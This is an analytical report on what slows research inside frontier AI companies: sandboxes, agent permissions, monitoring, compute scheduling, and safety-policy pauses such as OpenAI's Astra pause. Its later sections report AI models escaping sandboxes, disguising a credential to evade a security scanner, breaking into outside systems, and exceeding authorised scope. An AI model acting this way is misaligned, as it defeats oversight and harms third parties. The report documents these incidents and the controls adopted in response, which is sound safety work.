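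Companies also run risky work in sandboxes, isolated environments where a program can't reach the company's other systems. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company now requires stronger sandboxes for any work that executes code written by a model. It also cut higher-risk work off from the internet more thoroughly, removed shared services that attackers might exploit, and reduced permanent privileges. Much of the delay probably comes at the start, when engineers must rebuild experiments that relied on those shared services. After that, an experiment can run at close to its normal speed until it needs something from outside the sandbox.

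### Why access matters more for agents

The more an agent can read, run and change, the more useful it is and the more damage it can do. Pistillo and colleagues compare an agent that makes code run faster on AI chips with the automated researcher that companies hope to build. The chip agent needs little more than the code and some chips to test it on, while the automated researcher could design new kinds of models and influence how the company trains and tests them. With more permissions, an agent can run more and larger experiments and start more agents to help it without asking anyone. Pistillo and colleagues argue that these permissions make serious harm more likely and more severe.

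An Anthropic engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster, which let it find the setting that was crashing tens of thousands of jobs. With the same access, a mistake by Claude might have disrupted other people's work.

One compromise is to give each agent credentials that open only what it needs. This works well for predictable tasks. An agent that checks one dataset for duplicates every night needs to read that dataset and write a report. But when an agent is looking for a bug, nobody knows in advance which file contains it. If its credentials are too narrow, the agent has to wait for a person, and if they are broad enough for every possible bug, they barely restrict it.

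Companies also can't easily use the same approval rules for so many agents as they do for people. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 agents working on research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. If each agent asked for permission once a day and a person took two minutes to decide, the decisions would take 1,000 hours a day, or full-time work for 125 people. Expiring permissions are also awkward, because an agent whose access ends at six in the evening might otherwise have worked through the night, whereas an employee has often gone home by then.

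So far, companies seem to have mostly given agents access. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, examined agents at four AI developers for its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Akerman, METR found that the agents had permissions and oversight comparable to those of a human employee. METR saw none of the four companies impose strict limits on all agents or require a person to review their work, though one company gave its agents separate login credentials with tailored limits.

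If agents get much the same access as employees, security adds few obstacles that employees don't also face. This is the best reply to the claim that security holds agents back. But an agent with an employee's permissions is still subject to the same restrictions, including blocked connections and closed projects. METR's assessment also covered only February and March 2026, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have tightened their rules since then.

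In April, Anthropic decided that its use of autonomous agents had outgrown traditional access controls. It now either runs its most autonomous agents in sandboxes or has automatic classifiers check their actions, and software reviews changes to its infrastructure code before anyone merges them. In July, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, and responded with stricter isolation and more monitoring.

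Monitoring lets a company give agents broader access than it otherwise would. At OpenAI, simple detectors now check the most capable models while they use tools in training and tests, and send anything suspicious to AI investigators for a more thorough check. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern. For the most serious kind of alert, staff are supposed to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Because the agent doesn't have to wait for permission, false alarms cause most of the delay.

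OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed to run the models it covers, not 20% to the time research takes. If the monitored work used a third of the company's research compute, for example, monitoring would add about 7% to the total. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also applies the 20% only to "aspects of training".

### The pause on Astra

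In August 2026, OpenAI stopped some research involving GPT-6 Astra, a model still in development, because the company's security wasn't good enough. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. A model at this level could, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and develop ways to exploit them without human help.

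OpenAI introduced stricter requirements for work with such models, including isolated test environments, less access to networks and tools, stronger protection and encryption of the weights, and more monitoring. It then paused all internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet these requirements. Work that already met them could continue, so OpenAI never completely stopped developing the model.

On 18 August, 11 days later, some of Astra's training and testing met the new standard, but OpenAI wrote that "a significant number of workloads remain paused". Engineers still had to move these to the new environments and gave priority to research on safety and alignment, meaning work to make models behave as intended. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August. On 1 September, it was still holding back some smaller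 experimental runs while preparing to release Astra itself.

OpenAI gave no single end date for the Astra pause. Some work stopped for at least 11 days, and some may have stopped for more than three weeks, if the small runs still on hold in September were among those OpenAI paused on 7 August. The company's two-week suspension of some training after the July incident was a separate decision.

The pause is strong evidence that friction inside an AI company can stop research that the model and the staff are able to do. It also counts against Davidson's argument that friction mostly slows mediocre AI, because OpenAI imposed these restrictions in response to Astra's capabilities and would not have imposed them on a weaker model.

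But much of the delay came from upgrading the environments after the model existed. OpenAI can use the new environments for its next model, which may be delayed less unless it needs even stricter ones. Anthropic tried to avoid this problem in 2025 by starting to prepare its ASL-3 protections before it had a model that clearly needed them.

### How much security slows research

There seems to be no well-founded estimate of how much security slows AI research now, or how much it would at level 5. Commentators disagree widely and offer no measurements. The Apollo researcher expects state-proof security to slow research "a lot" and lists likely delays, such as waiting for approval to run an experiment or for someone to unlock a workspace after a false alarm. AI Lab Watch's author calls level 5 "very costly" because it would slow development. Both are informed opinions, but no AI company has tried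 to work at that level of security.

The companies publish little of what they know. In 2025, Anthropic wrote that its stricter rules for changing sensitive code worked "without significantly reducing engineering velocity", partly because Claude helped to review routine changes. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that meeting its new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Neither company gave a figure in hours or days. The statements don't necessarily conflict, since Anthropic was describing one set of rules that it had planned in advance, while OpenAI was describing an urgent rebuild of its research environments.

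The available figures measure the effort spent on security, not the research it displaces. In May 2025, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security or related roles. In the push that began in April 2026, the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer. If all 150 engineers spent two months on the push, that would be 25 person-years of work. Some researchers also moved from training models to security and safeguards, but Anthropic doesn't say how many. Experts cited by Fortune estimated that OpenAI used $4 million to $15 million of compute to investigate the July incident.

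Even if someone had measured these delays a few years ago, the result would be out of date, because a fixed delay takes up a larger share of a project when the other work gets faster (Amdahl's law). Six approvals of three working hours each take up 18% of a project with ten days of other work, but 53% if agents cut that work to two days.

A company could measure fairly easily how much security rules slow its work. Its systems already record when somebody asks for access, when they get it, and how often an agent's action fails for lack of permission. The company could also move some teams to isolated environments a month before others and compare how many experiments each group finishes. It would be harder to find out what researchers would have discovered if they had known about each other's work.

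AI may reduce some of the work and delays that security rules cause. OpenAI expects its models to do most of its security work soon, and AI Lab Watch predicts that AI will greatly speed up parts of that work before companies need level 5. AI could rebuild an experiment for a new sandbox or decide on a routine request within seconds, but researchers still couldn't have the conversations that secrecy rules forbid.

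Strict security might also prevent researchers from using the best AI. The Apollo researcher expects that a company with security strong enough to keep out states couldn't let many people or agents work freely with its latest models, and would have to limit how researchers use any model it doesn't yet trust. In early 2025, the researcher thought these limits might not seem like a major drawback, but would become one when models could do research as well as people.

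## Who gets computing power inside an AI company?

An agent that has written a good program, got it through review and received permission to run it still needs chips to run it on. AI companies don't have enough chips for everything their staff want to try, so someone has to decide whose work waits.

### Who wants the chips

Large training runs need the most chips at once. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI and computing, estimates that OpenAI trained its GPT-4.5 model on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for roughly three to five months. Researchers also run many smaller experiments to find out what should go into the next large run. Running released models for customers, which engineers call inference, also uses chips. Safety researchers need chips for tests and alignment research.

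The newest demand for computing power comes from the company's own agents. Each agent is a model running on chips, so an engineer who starts twenty of them leaves fewer chips for everybody else. TechSpot reports that job candidates often ask Thibault Sottiaux, an engineer at OpenAI, how much dedicated inference compute they would get. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in February 2026 that this amount increasingly determines how productive an engineer is.

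Research used to take most of the compute. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for R&D and $1.8 billion on inference. These figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the last quarter. Epoch also had to guess how OpenAI's accounts spread research costs over several years.

About a tenth of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on R&D compute went on the final training runs of released models. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data, models that OpenAI never released and other research. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, where final runs took 22.6% (MiniMax) and 12.3% (Z.ai) of R&D compute spending. Most research compute therefore goes on the kind of exploratory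 work that agents could greatly expand.

Customers have since gained a larger share of OpenAI's compute. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025. R&D's share had fallen from nearly three quarters, but OpenAI's total capacity roughly quadrupled over the year. If the capacity was used in the same proportions as the money, R&D still got about 2.7 times as much compute as before. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for R&D and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025.

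None of these breakdowns separates the chips that run a company's own agents from those that run experiments. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* guesses that a leading company that has automated much of its research would use 5–10% of its compute to run its AI researchers, 35% for their experiments and 20% to generate training data.

### How Google and OpenAI divide their chips

Google designs AI chips and supplies them to other companies, including Anthropic, but its own researchers have to compete for them. Bloomberg described this competition in a May 2026 article, which the Los Angeles Times also published under the title *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit*.

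Until 2023, Google had two AI laboratories, DeepMind and the more loosely run Google Brain. Researchers at Brain received credits to spend on chips in an internal market, where the price rose and fell with demand. Some pooled their credits, or used those of teammates who were asleep or on holiday. A few colleagues could therefore back an idea without first persuading a manager.

Google merged the two laboratories that year to catch up with OpenAI. It still sets aside some compute for individual researchers, but according to Andrew Dai, who used to work there, this pool shrinks when the company is training a large model. Dai says researchers who want more compute often choose short-term questions whose answers could go into the next version of Gemini, Google's main model, because leaders find such work easier to justify. In 2024, one large training run led Google to pause some research projects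 for about three months, and some people gave up on theirs.

Dai left Google to pursue his own idea. In the summer of 2025, he photographed a board game and asked Gemini who was winning. Neither Gemini nor its rivals could tell. He wanted to build a model that understood images better but concluded that he would never get enough compute for it at Google, so he founded a company to build it.

Google replied that it has a "rigorous, ongoing process" for giving compute to its top priorities, including current customers and long-term research. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has said that leaders make sure Google DeepMind has what it needs to build cutting-edge models. Neither statement contradicts Dai, whose complaint is about research that doesn't feed into those models.

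Even famous researchers can lose computing power. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back Noam Shazeer, a pioneering AI researcher who had left to start a company. Less than two years later, he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and soon afterwards he left for OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal reported this in an October 2026 article, which the Hindustan Times republished as *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. The article also reported that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides the formal process and moves compute to projects he considers important. Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind until August, has complained that long-term research gets too little compute.

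Most of the people Bloomberg names left Google to found companies, so they have some interest in making Google sound restrictive. Their accounts also leave out the projects that Google was right to turn down. But the two articles describe similar pressures and rely on different people.

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. It promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Fortune (2024), citing about six people familiar with the team, reported that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. According to Quartz's summary of the report, the team's computing budget never came close to 20%. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned. The company later said it was still keeping the promise, which it described as covering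 safety work more broadly.

Even if OpenAI had kept the promise exactly as worded, the team's share of computing power would have shrunk quickly as the company added chips. Epoch estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023 and about 1.7 million two years later. If "secured so far" meant the chips OpenAI had in 2023, a fifth of them would have made up just over 1% of its capacity by the end of 2025.

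By early 2026, researchers working on other topics had similar complaints. OpenAI's researchers apply to top executives for compute credits, according to *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a Financial Times report republished by The Irish Times. People close to the company said that OpenAI often rejected requests from researchers who didn't work on language models, or gave them too little compute to test their ideas properly. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, disagreed and said that long-term, foundational research still received most of the company's compute. Both accounts can be true if most of that research is about language models.

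Jerry Tworek, who had led OpenAI's work on reasoning, wanted to study models that keep learning from new data after training. According to people close to him, OpenAI's leaders refused him more compute and staff. He left in January 2026. The chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reportedly thought Tworek's approach was less promising than OpenAI's existing one. Outsiders can't tell whether Pachocki was right, and OpenAI couldn't be certain at the time, so the refusal may have been a sensible use of scarce chips or a missed chance at an important discovery.

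### How a scheduler chooses the next job

Executives decide how much compute each project should get, but a program called a scheduler selects which job starts next. In *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters* (2026), the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit that trains open models, explains how it rebuilt its scheduler. About 150 researchers there share several thousand chips, and at any moment they want two to three times as many as Ai2 has.

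Ai2's old scheduler ran jobs by priority. Researchers set the priority of their own jobs and faced no penalty for choosing the highest level, so eventually only jobs at that level ran. Researchers could also protect jobs from interruption, up to a limit for each team. Some ran protected jobs that did nothing, to hold chips for later, because a quick test could otherwise take too long to start. Ai2 then tried giving important projects their own chips, but these sat idle whenever a project had nothing ready to run.

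Under the new system, managers divide up chip time instead of chips, and they do this before anyone submits a job. *Ai2의 GPU 인프라 개선 사례* (Park, 2026), a Korean account of the change, gives the example of a programme that gets 70% of the time and assigns half of that to one of its projects. The project is then entitled to 35% of the total, no matter how many jobs other teams have waiting.

A researcher who submits a job pays for its chip time out of the project's budget. The scheduler doesn't protect unpaid jobs from interruption. A team can still hold on to chips for later, but doing so now uses up its own budget.

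When chips become free, a typical fair-share scheduler gives priority to waiting jobs from the project that is furthest below its entitlement. Suppose one project is entitled to 35% of the computing time but has recently had 25%, while another is entitled to 20% and has had 22%. The first project's job runs next, even if the second project submitted its job earlier.

Once a job starts, it can run without interruption for a guaranteed minimum time. After that, the scheduler may stop it to make room for another project's job. This is called time-slicing, because jobs take turns on the same chips. A long job has to save its progress regularly so that it can resume later.

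Ai2 tried this for 30 days. Teams received 98% of the chip time that managers had promised them, and each of the 15 allocations received at least 90%. The time within which 90% of debugging jobs started fell from two hours to 30 seconds. Repairs that needed a person fell by 74%, because jobs now leave a faulty machine once their guaranteed time is up. But interactive sessions, in which a researcher works directly on the chips, now have at most eight hours of protection. Large jobs can also wait longer, because the free chips may be scattered in blocks too small for them.

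Short waits matter even more to an agent than to a person, who would sleep through part of a long wait anyway. An agent that fixes a bug by trial and error might need ten test runs. If each run waits two hours, the agent loses 20 hours, but if each waits 30 seconds, it loses only five minutes.

Runway, which makes video-generation models, reserves quotas of chips for critical work and lets other jobs borrow idle chips until their owners need them. This raised the share of chips in use by more than 20 percentage points, according to Runway's *No Idle GPUs*. The company also uses its customer-serving chips for research when customers are less active, such as at night. Moving a machine takes 20 to 60 minutes, according to Runway's *Borrowing the Night*, so the company plans these moves in advance.

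Frontier companies still have a harder problem than Ai2. Ai2 doesn't have a billion users to serve, and its largest cluster has 1,024 chips, far fewer than OpenAI needed for GPT-4.5. A training run as large as GPT-4.5's can't easily alternate with hundreds of small experiments. Budgets also protect researchers only as long as leaders respect them, and Brin reportedly doesn't always respect them at Google. Ai2's figures therefore show what a good scheduler can do for a research cluster, but not how long researchers at Google or OpenAI wait.

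### How much of the wait is friction

If a company has 1,000 chips and its researchers want 2,500, some work has to wait because chips are scarce. Friction makes this worse if it leaves chips idle while a job waits, or keeps them running a weak experiment while a better one waits.

Computing power is scarce. "We are compute constrained in the near term," Pichai said in 2026. In Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*, Brockman predicts that there won't be enough compute in the world to meet demand. The price of renting an H100 chip on a one-year contract rose 60% in a year, according to figures quoted by the Wall Street Journal. In May 2026, Anthropic leased more than 300 megawatts of computing capacity from SpaceX, a rival whose chief executive, Elon Musk, had often criticised it. Anthropic had probably run out of easy ways to find more chips internally.

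But Ai2 cut the wait for debugging jobs from hours to seconds without adding any chips, so a shortage of chips caused almost none of that wait. Before and after the change, 98% of its chips were assigned to jobs. A company can therefore have nearly all its chips occupied and still waste a lot of its researchers' time. Under Ai2's old system, some occupied chips also did no useful work, because researchers ran empty jobs on them to hold their place.

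Denain and Wu point out that experiments generally use chips less efficiently than final training runs do, because chips stand idle between runs, during debugging and after jobs fail. Agents could reduce this waste, which would ease a shortage of compute without new data centres. For example, an agent that notices a crashed job at 3 a.m. can fix and restart it, when the chips might otherwise stand idle until morning.

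The loss from backing the wrong projects is much harder to estimate. Ioannis Antonoglou, who worked on Gemini, thought Google put too little compute into post-training, the stage after a model has learned from its main body of data. He and a colleague expected the next big advance to come from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and they left in 2024 to found a company. Frontier companies have since put a great deal of compute into reinforcement learning, so he seems to have been right. But such examples are easy to find in hindsight, and no one keeps a list of rejected ideas that would have failed.

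Putting customers before research can make sense because customers bring in money for more chips. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. A company that turned customers away to free up chips for research could have less research compute a year later. Giving customers priority mainly hurts projects that need many chips now and won't make money soon.

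A researcher who may lose her chips to a training run will also choose smaller and safer projects than one who can count on getting 500 chips in March. Dai said part of the appeal of a start-up was that nobody could take away the compute he had paid for. Google offered Anna Goldie, another former DeepMind researcher, more compute to stay, but she turned it down. At her own company, she said, she doesn't have to ask "10 layers above me for permission".

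### Whether more AI researchers help if the chips stay the same

Suppose a company manages its chips perfectly but can't get more of them. If AI gives it ten times as much research labour, how much more research will it get done?

That depends on the elasticity of substitution, which Demirer and colleagues estimated for AI output and human effort, but this time between labour and compute. If labour and compute have equal weight, research output is:

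Y = (0.5 × Lʳ + 0.5 × Cʳ)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

*L* is labour and *C* is compute, both measured relative to today, so they start at 1. The elasticity is *σ*. At exactly 1, the formula turns into the square root of *L* × *C*. If compute stays the same and labour grows, output rises as follows:

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | 2 times |
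| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | no limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is below 1, economists call them complements, and even brilliant researchers with too few chips soon run out of experiments they can do. If it is above 1, they are substitutes, and researchers can largely replace extra experiments with more thinking, for instance by planning carefully, as Davidson expects, or by testing ideas on tiny models.

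This simple version assumes that the extra labour uses no chips, but agents do. If a company takes a tenth of its experimental compute to run agents that provide ten times the labour, output at an elasticity of 0.5 rises to 1.65 times its original level instead of 1.8 times. If the agents need half the compute, output falls to 0.95 times its original level. At an elasticity of 2, output would still rise to 3.7 times its original level, even with half the compute going to agents. Using chips for agents therefore raises output if labour can replace experiments, but may lower it if labour can't.

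Some sceptics argue that compute limits research more than a lack of engineers does, because companies with billions to spend would otherwise hire more engineers. But companies already spend very large sums on people, as Google did on Shazeer, and the supply of first-rate researchers is limited. If AI could match those researchers, it might ease a shortage that companies can't fix by spending more.

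In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, that suggests compute and people can substitute for each other.

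In the baseline version, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour was 2.58. This means that when pay rose by 1% relative to the price of compute, companies used about 2.6% more compute per employee. If labour and compute had equal weights, ten times the labour would multiply output by about 4.6, even with no extra chips.

Their other version allows for the growth of frontier models. A technique that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so useful experiments may have to grow as models do. Whitfill and Wu replaced the amount of compute with the number of near-frontier-scale experiments a company could run. This gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more large experiments.

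The two results imply opposite answers, and the data aren't good enough to choose between them. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The staff numbers include people who don't do research, and many of the wages are estimates based on sources such as job adverts. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, the baseline elasticity fell from above 1 to 0.89. They describe this as qualitatively similar to their main result, but an elasticity below 1 would mean that labour and compute are complements.

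The biggest weakness of Whitfill and Wu's analysis is that they had no direct data on research compute. One press report said that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company in every year. This assumption most weakens the version with large experiments, which calculates the number of experiments by dividing research compute by training compute. With a fixed ratio, that number stays constant for the whole decade. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their estimate of research compute "could be badly wrong".

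Denain and Wu's newer figures give more reason to doubt that the ratio is constant. For every dollar spent on final training runs, OpenAI spent about $9 on other R&D compute, Z.ai about $7 and MiniMax about $3.40. Whitfill and Wu allow for lasting differences between companies, but changes in a company's ratio over time would still distort their estimates. Denain and Wu give only one figure for each company, so we can't tell from their data whether the ratios changed.

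Whitfill and Wu don't say which version is right. The baseline has the better data, but adding the size of training runs completely changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if the baseline described research correctly. Their data also end in 2024, before agents did much of the work, and they treat all labour as human and of equal quality.

They wanted to know whether AI could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which it improves its own algorithms faster and faster without more chips. They find that if labour and compute are complements, this could happen only if better algorithms made the next improvement easier to find. They consider that implausible, because human researchers alone would then have been enough to cause an explosion. If labour and compute are substitutes, an explosion is possible but not certain, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than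 AI's ability to find them.

More recent work hasn't settled how much compute shortages limit AI progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats shortages of compute for experiments, for running AI and for training as separate possible bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves shortages of experimental and training compute out of its model. Forecasters still disagree about how much of AI's recent acceleration came from compute.

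Much depends on how well researchers can predict the results of large experiments from small ones. If a test at a thousandth of the full size gives a reliable answer, a company can run a thousand tests with the compute for one full-sized experiment. Whitfill and Wu assume that this ability doesn't change. If AI were much better than people at such predictions, a company could learn much more from the same chips, even if large experiments are indispensable. A company with a million AI researchers that were no better than people at this would still have to choose which few of their ideas to test at full scale.

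## When do a company's own safety policies stop its work?

A company may decide that a model is too dangerous to run, even when an agent's code has passed review and chips are available. Frontier AI companies explain how they make such decisions in safety frameworks, which are published policies that set out the safeguards, tests or pauses required for different capabilities. A framework can delay a model's release, which mostly costs the company revenue. It can also keep the company's own researchers from training or using a model, which slows AI research directly.

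### From a test result to a halt

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas in which a model's capabilities could lead to severe harm. One covers biology and chemistry, and another covers hacking. A model reaches the "Critical" level in hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws on its own, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

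A model at the Critical level needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release, so at this level the framework also affects researchers. OpenAI therefore paused some work on GPT-6 Astra in August. The framework required the company to slow development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

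Uncertainty about a model's abilities can be enough to cause a delay. OpenAI acted more than three weeks before it concluded that Astra was at the Critical level.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. Another concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could commit sabotage, which Anthropic expects to apply first to models that AI companies use internally. The fourth, "automated R&D", is the most relevant to the speed of AI research. A model crosses it if either of these is true:

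- Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.
- AI progress has become at least twice as fast, plausibly in large part because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further.

"Twice as fast" means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a company normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, for a combined ninefold gain. To progress twice as fast, it would have to achieve an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a single year. The baseline is the fastest progress over at least three model generations before AI contributed much to research.

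In July, Anthropic clarified that a model doesn't cross this threshold if overall progress is steady, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Suppose AI tools double what researchers get done, but longer queues for chips and reviewers halve it again. Progress stays at 9 times a year, so the model doesn't cross the threshold. Anthropic's reason is that the trend may then continue, which is sensible for a threshold meant to detect runaway acceleration. But delays such as these can also postpone the policy's strictest demands. If the company then removed the delays, progress could speed up suddenly, leaving it less time to prepare.

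Crossing the threshold wouldn't automatically stop any work. Anthropic plans to run ambitious security projects, keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for problems, and test its models' behaviour systematically. It recommends much more for the industry as a whole, including security at roughly RAND's level 4 and controls that even a company's chief executive couldn't get around. Following those recommendations would cause many of the delays that come with strict security, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them alone.

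### Approval and checks before internal use

At Anthropic, staff experts assess the risks and draft a "Risk Report", which colleagues criticise. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the report is good enough and what it means for development and deployment. The officer also approves relevant decisions about developing or deploying models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, holds that post, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

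Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must also approve the report when Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose.

Anthropic's requirement to publish risk analyses probably doesn't delay many experiments. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with every new model. If it finds that a model its staff already use is significantly riskier than those it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days from that finding to publish an analysis. Researchers can therefore work with the model before the analysis appears. Under the policy, later reports should also discuss whether decisions to deploy such models internally still seem reasonable.

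Testing takes staff time even when it doesn't delay anything. Anthropic used to reassess its models comprehensively every three months. In 2024 it changed this to every six months, or sooner if a model's effective compute had grown fourfold, after finding that the three-month schedule forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones.

OpenAI approved a model for internal use and then had to withdraw it. According to the company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI had built the model to work alone for very long periods, and the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave some staff access and monitored how they used it. The model then misbehaved in ways that the tests before deployment had missed.

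In one case, staff had told the model to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but the task instructions said to post them on GitHub. The model followed the task instructions. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and published the results. Earlier models had given up at the same obstacle. In another case, the model disguised a credential so that a security scanner wouldn't recognise it.

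OpenAI withdrew the model and turned these failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions better during long sessions and added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions, since each step can seem harmless on its own. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged those they missed to be low in severity.

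Some staff got the model back several weeks before OpenAI described the episode on 20 July, but the company doesn't say how long they had been without it. Even after access returned, the monitor could pause a session until the user had checked it. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious, so it sometimes interrupted harmless work.

The tests before deployment missed the problem, so running them faster wouldn't have prevented this delay. A longer trial might have caught it, but would also have kept the model from researchers for longer at the start. A company that saves time by testing less can therefore lose that time later if it has to withdraw the model.

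### How Anthropic changed its pledge to pause

Until 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contained a much firmer rule. The 2024 version kept the company's commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. An earlier edition allowed the company to deploy or even store a model only if the model was far enough from the next threshold, or if the company had put the required safeguards in place and checked that they were sufficient. These limits applied regardless of what competitors did.

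Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite of its safety policy on 24 February. The new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do useful safety research. It says this hasn't happened yet but seems likely enough to prepare for.

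The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay its work in two situations. Both involve what it calls a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the automated R&D threshold:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
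- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Suppose Anthropic crosses the threshold with two competitors six weeks behind, only one of which has good safeguards. Neither commitment applies, because Anthropic doesn't have a clear lead and not every competitor has good safeguards. A pause would hurt Anthropic most in this kind of race, which is also where outsiders might most want a firm promise. In April, the company added that it might also pause in situations the two commitments don't cover, and the current text says it would "strongly consider" doing so.

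OpenAI updated its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that under the updated policy, the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

The strictest parts of either policy may not be legally binding. California's SB 53 requires companies to follow the framework they publish under it, but Anthropic says it covers the law's specific requirements in separate documents. OpenAI also has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets rules in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework also includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. A company could presumably relax those practices without breaking the law.

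### What stopped in 2026

Apart from the August pause on Astra, these are the main stoppages that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed or the press reported in 2026:

| Date | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed 20 July | OpenAI's long-running model ignored restrictions | Its internal use | Work on its safeguards | Not published |
| From 20 July | OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems | Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models meant for release | Some research, under stricter controls | Two weeks |
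| Until 28 August | Same incident | OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and tests | 39 days at most, if the hold began on 20 July |
| Disclosed 31 August | Anthropic's models got into outside systems during tests | External hacking tests and higher-risk training environments | Lower-risk training | Several weeks for the training environments |
| 20 September | An OpenAI research model got limited internet access | Training, testing and tool use of OpenAI's most capable models | Work on less capable models | 11 days |
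| Reported 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope | Its public release, planned for October | Not reported | No end date reported |

OpenAI's July stoppages began after agents in one of its hacking tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any work that could run code or reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work item by item to decide what could safely restart.

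The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models that OpenAI meant to release. The largest run waited longer because the company first wanted evidence from smaller runs that the model would behave as intended and that the safeguards worked. OpenAI said in a newsletter that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products".

Anthropic disclosed in its August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused some training environments, which are sets of tasks and tools that models practise with during reinforcement learning. Its pause seems to have been more selective than OpenAI's, since it applied to the riskier environments rather than to all reinforcement learning for its newest models.

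*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) covers OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Unlike the other cases, this one concerns a release. Researchers might still have been able to use the model, in which case the decision hurt OpenAI's revenue more than its research.

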